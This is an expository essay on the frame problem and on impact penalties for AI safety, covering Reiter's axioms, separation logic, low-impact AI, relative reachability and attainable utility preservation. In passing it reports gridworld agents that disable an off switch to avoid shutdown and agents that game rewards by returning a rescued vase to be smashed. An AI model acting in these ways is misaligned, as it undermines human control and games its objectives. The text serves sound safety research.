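Suppose that, in the model, only opening the valve can make the air unsafe. A verifier can then prove that the air stays safe when the planner closes the vents. The model includes all the variables it needs, but it omits the effect of the vents on the air.

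Reiter's method makes a missing cause harder to notice. An engineer writing 9,800 frame axioms by hand would eventually have to write "closing the vents does not make the air unsafe", and might question whether it was true. With Reiter's formulas, nobody writes that sentence, because it follows automatically from an incomplete list of causes.

Without a frame assumption, the verifier could not prove that anything stayed the same, so it would reject nearly every plan, as it would with the vacuous models described earlier. A disturbance bound is a compromise that replaces "unchanged" with "changed by at most a stated amount".

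### The frame rule

Programmers face the same problem when they prove things about software. A program may use a few of a computer's billions of memory cells, and nobody wants to prove separately that each of the others stays the same. Separation logic, which Peter O'Hearn, John Reynolds and others developed around 2000, lets programmers prove this for all the other cells at once.

Its basic statement is {P} C {Q}. This means that if P describes the memory before the program C runs, then C runs without a memory fault and, if it finishes, Q describes the memory afterwards. The frame rule is:

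from {P} C {Q}, infer {P ∗ R} C {Q ∗ R}

The star means that the memory divides into two parts with no cell in common, one described by P and the other by R. For example, suppose C writes 4 into cell 10, which previously held 3. A proof about cell 10 then also applies to a memory in which cell 11 holds 7, and cell 11 still holds 7 afterwards. R could also describe a million other cells. The rule also requires that C not assign a new value to any program variable that appears in R.

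The rule is valid because of a locality condition, which lets C use only the cells that P describes and any new ones it allocates while running. If C tries to read or write any other cell, that is a fault in the logic, and {P} C {Q} cannot be proved. A programmer who forgets to include a cell in P therefore gets a failed proof instead of a false one. This is an advantage over Reiter's formulas, where a forgotten cause leads to a wrong answer without any warning.

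But the protection comes from a mathematical definition of how programs use memory, and on real chips Rowhammer breaks the locality condition. A planner's physical actions have even less protection. When a robot arm affects something missing from its list, no fault occurs to stop it. Walls and fixed actuators are partial substitutes, but engineers have to test them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved, which seems fair. With Reiter's formulas or the frame rule, a verifier can efficiently state which variables in a model do not change. But neither method can reveal that the model lacks a variable or a cause, because neither uses evidence about the world outside the model.

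### What counts as relevant

Philosophers took up the frame problem in a broader form. Daniel Dennett asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true when it acts, and Jerry Fodor asked how a robot could determine which beliefs to reconsider. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a robot taking a teacup from a cupboard. The robot has to update its record of the cup's position but not of the room's temperature. If a spoon was in the cup, it has to update the spoon's position too. The robot could check only the relevant facts, but relevance depends on the task, and Fodor held that anything might turn out to be relevant.

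Much of this debate concerns how a mind can work quickly, which is less of a problem for a verifier that can spend a week on one plan. The question of relevance matters more, because Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to include every effect relevant to the safety specification, and if Fodor is right, no general rule determines in advance which effects those are. His claim is probably too strong for a sealed box in an empty cellar, but much more plausible for a planner that deals with people.

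Fodor also questioned whether most things stay the same when somebody acts. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes a property of every particle in the universe. This deliberately silly example shows that "most properties stay the same" is true only for a sensible choice of properties. Anyone measuring how much a plan changes the world has to choose sensible properties.

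### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

Several AI researchers have tried to limit harmful side effects without listing them, by penalising change in general. In Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, the AI system maximises

U = u − μR

where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact counts. To calculate R, designers describe the world with a very large number of varied measurements. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and think millions or billions of variables would be needed. If V is one complete set of values, X is the event that the AI is turned on, and ¬X is the event that it is not, one version of the penalty is

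R = max over V of | P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X) |

R is based on a comparison of probabilities because even a tiny action eventually changes the position of every atom. If an AI serves apricots to a capricious voter, who then decides a tied election, the consequences are large. But the AI could not have predicted them, so they hardly affect R.

This formula can give a tiny R even when the AI changes a lot. With 100 independent yes-or-no variables, each equally likely to go either way without the AI, every complete set of values has a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰. If the AI makes one variable certain, the probability of half the sets rises to 2⁻⁹⁹ and that of the others falls to zero, so R is only 2⁻¹⁰⁰. Even if it fixes 50 of the variables, R is still less than one part in 10¹⁴. Designers would need an enormous μ to make such changes count, or they could compare the variables one at a time. Armstrong and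 Levinstein allow for other versions of the formula.

The idea gives some protection against omitted variables. Nobody has to name the harm in advance, because an AI that seized control of the world would almost certainly disturb something on the list. But the method is meant for sweeping changes like that, and it may miss a local harm such as carbon monoxide in one flat, which might leave no noticeable trace in Dhaka or Shanghai.

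A cause missing from the model is more damaging. The AI calculates R from its own predictions. If its model left out carbon monoxide, it would predict the same number of people alive in the building with the vents open or closed, even if that number were on the list.

The paper reports no experiments. Its most interesting result is a thought experiment about using low-impact systems to achieve a large effect. An asteroid is approaching, and two AIs, Alice and Bob, each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at it. Alice's objective counts only worlds in which Bob is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses without Bob's coordinate, so providing Alice's has little impact. Bob's objective likewise counts only worlds in which Alice is switched off. Both give correct coordinates, and the laser deflects the asteroid.

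Armstrong and Levinstein present this as a way to get useful work from cautious systems. It also shows the effect of an omission, since each AI has a low impact only in a model of the world that leaves out the other. They acknowledge that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large, unwanted impact. They suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's outputs, but call this a patch.

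*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects often penalises departures from a baseline in which the agent takes no action. The paper uses its own baseline differently, to judge how well an agent performs.

### Keeping other states within reach

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, explicitly connect side effects with the frame problem. They worked with agents that learn from numerical rewards in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares. Their penalty measures how many possible states of the world an agent has put out of reach. Write R(x; y) for how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, with 1 for a state it is already in and 0 for one it can never reach. If s is the present state, s′ the baseline state and S the set of all states, the penalty is

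d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × sum over all states z of max( R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 )

The agent loses points for every state that is harder to reach than it would have been from the baseline.

In one test, a box stood between the agent and its goal. The shortest route pushed the box into a corner, where it would be permanently stuck, and a slightly longer route pushed it to the side. Agents with this penalty came close to the best possible score. Agents with a simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, scored zero. The agent couldn't exactly undo either push, because it would end up on the other side of the box. The simpler penalty was therefore at its maximum on both routes, so the agent took the shorter one.

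The choice of baseline mattered as much as the formula. When the baseline was the starting state, an agent in a simulated sushi restaurant took a dish off the conveyor belt to stop a customer from eating it, which would have been irreversible. When the baseline was a world where the agent had never acted, some agents earned a reward for rescuing a vase from a belt and then put it back to be smashed, because it would have broken without them.

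A third baseline, the stepwise baseline of *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It removed both kinds of bad behaviour in the gridworlds. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) uses it in a penalty for side effects. To include delayed effects, the program also has to predict what would follow each choice if the agent then did nothing.

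Doing nothing is not always a sensible standard. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing would soon lead to a crash. An agent judged against that crash would get no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* mentions a reference value that Kosoy proposed in 2021 for agents that can hand decisions to a person, which is the expected performance of an agent that always hands them over. For the heated flat, that would mean comparing the planner with people who run their own heater.

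The flat also shows how omitting a variable affects the penalty. If the model includes only whether the vents are open and whether the room is warm, it has four states. The planner can move between all of them, so if R counts only whether a state can be reached at all, the penalty for closing the vents is zero. Adding whether the occupants are alive makes eight states. All eight are reachable while the occupants are alive, but only four are reachable once they are dead, so the penalty for a fatal plan is 4/8, or 0.5. The formula penalizes that plan only after somebody adds the variable and its connection to the vents.

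Designers also have a computational reason to leave variables out, because the exact measure compares every pair of states. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states and a trillion pairs, and each further variable multiplies the number of pairs by four. Krakovna and colleagues say the exact measure is impractical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a representative selection of states. They also relied on a perfect model of the environment to calculate what would have happened if the agent had done nothing.

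Even a complete list of states would miss some harms. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) points out that an AI assistant can reduce a bystander's influence without making any state unreachable, because other agents' actions can still lead to those states. The paper proposes measuring how strongly the bystander's own actions affect what happens next. This proposal corrects the choice of what to measure, which is a different problem from an omitted variable.

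### Protecting abilities

Turner and colleagues extended the idea from reachable states to the agent's ability to pursue other goals. They call the method attainable utility preservation. Designers choose a set of auxiliary rewards, R₁ to R_N, which need not resemble what they really want. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the total reward of type i that the agent could still collect if it took action a in state s and then did its best to collect that reward. The penalty compares this with the value for doing nothing, written ∅:

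Penalty(s, a) = sum over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

The agent then maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

where R is the reward for its actual task, λ sets the degree of caution, and Scale, usually the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅), keeps the penalty in proportion. An agent that breaks an expensive machine loses the ability to do many things with it, so several of the Qᵢ fall at once. Gains in ability also count. Otherwise an agent could disable its off switch without penalty, since staying on increases what it can achieve.

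The full version of the method produced the best behaviour in all five gridworld tests, while an ordinary learning agent failed three of them. The auxiliary rewards were random numbers attached to states, so they contained no information about which outcomes were bad. Turner and colleagues expected to need an enormous number of such rewards before one happened to discourage side effects, unless the ability to pursue one goal is correlated with the ability to pursue others. Five were enough, which is good evidence that these abilities are correlated in these small worlds.

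The successful agent planned with a perfect model of its world. A version without a model failed the off-switch test, because it compared only the immediate results of acting and waiting, and the shutdown came later. So the penalty covered delayed effects only when a model predicted them.

If the state leaves out carbon monoxide and the occupants' health, every random reward has the same value whether the occupants are well or dying. Adding more random rewards makes no difference, since they all depend on the same state variables.

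Having the agent learn its abilities from real experience would partly fix this. If soot from heavy use of the burner made it harder to warm the flat later, the agent would be less able to collect rewards for warmth. The penalty could then rise even though nobody had thought of soot. The gas would remain a problem, because the heater works just as well after the occupants have died. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the related criticism that the futures this method protects are the agent's own options. Its alternative puts a constraint on harm to those in the agent's care ahead of the agent's own objective.

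*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the Qᵢ with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts λ after each observed failure. This method guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of failures that somebody has defined and can observe.

In all these gridworlds, the agent's state included the box, the vase and the person it might bump into, but its reward gave it no reason to leave them alone. *HarvestBench* (2026) similarly tests whether language-model agents will spend fuel to avoid killing animals that the task's objectives never mention. An impact penalty could therefore make up for gaps in a guaranteed-safe system's safety specification, provided the world model already represents what the plan would damage and how.
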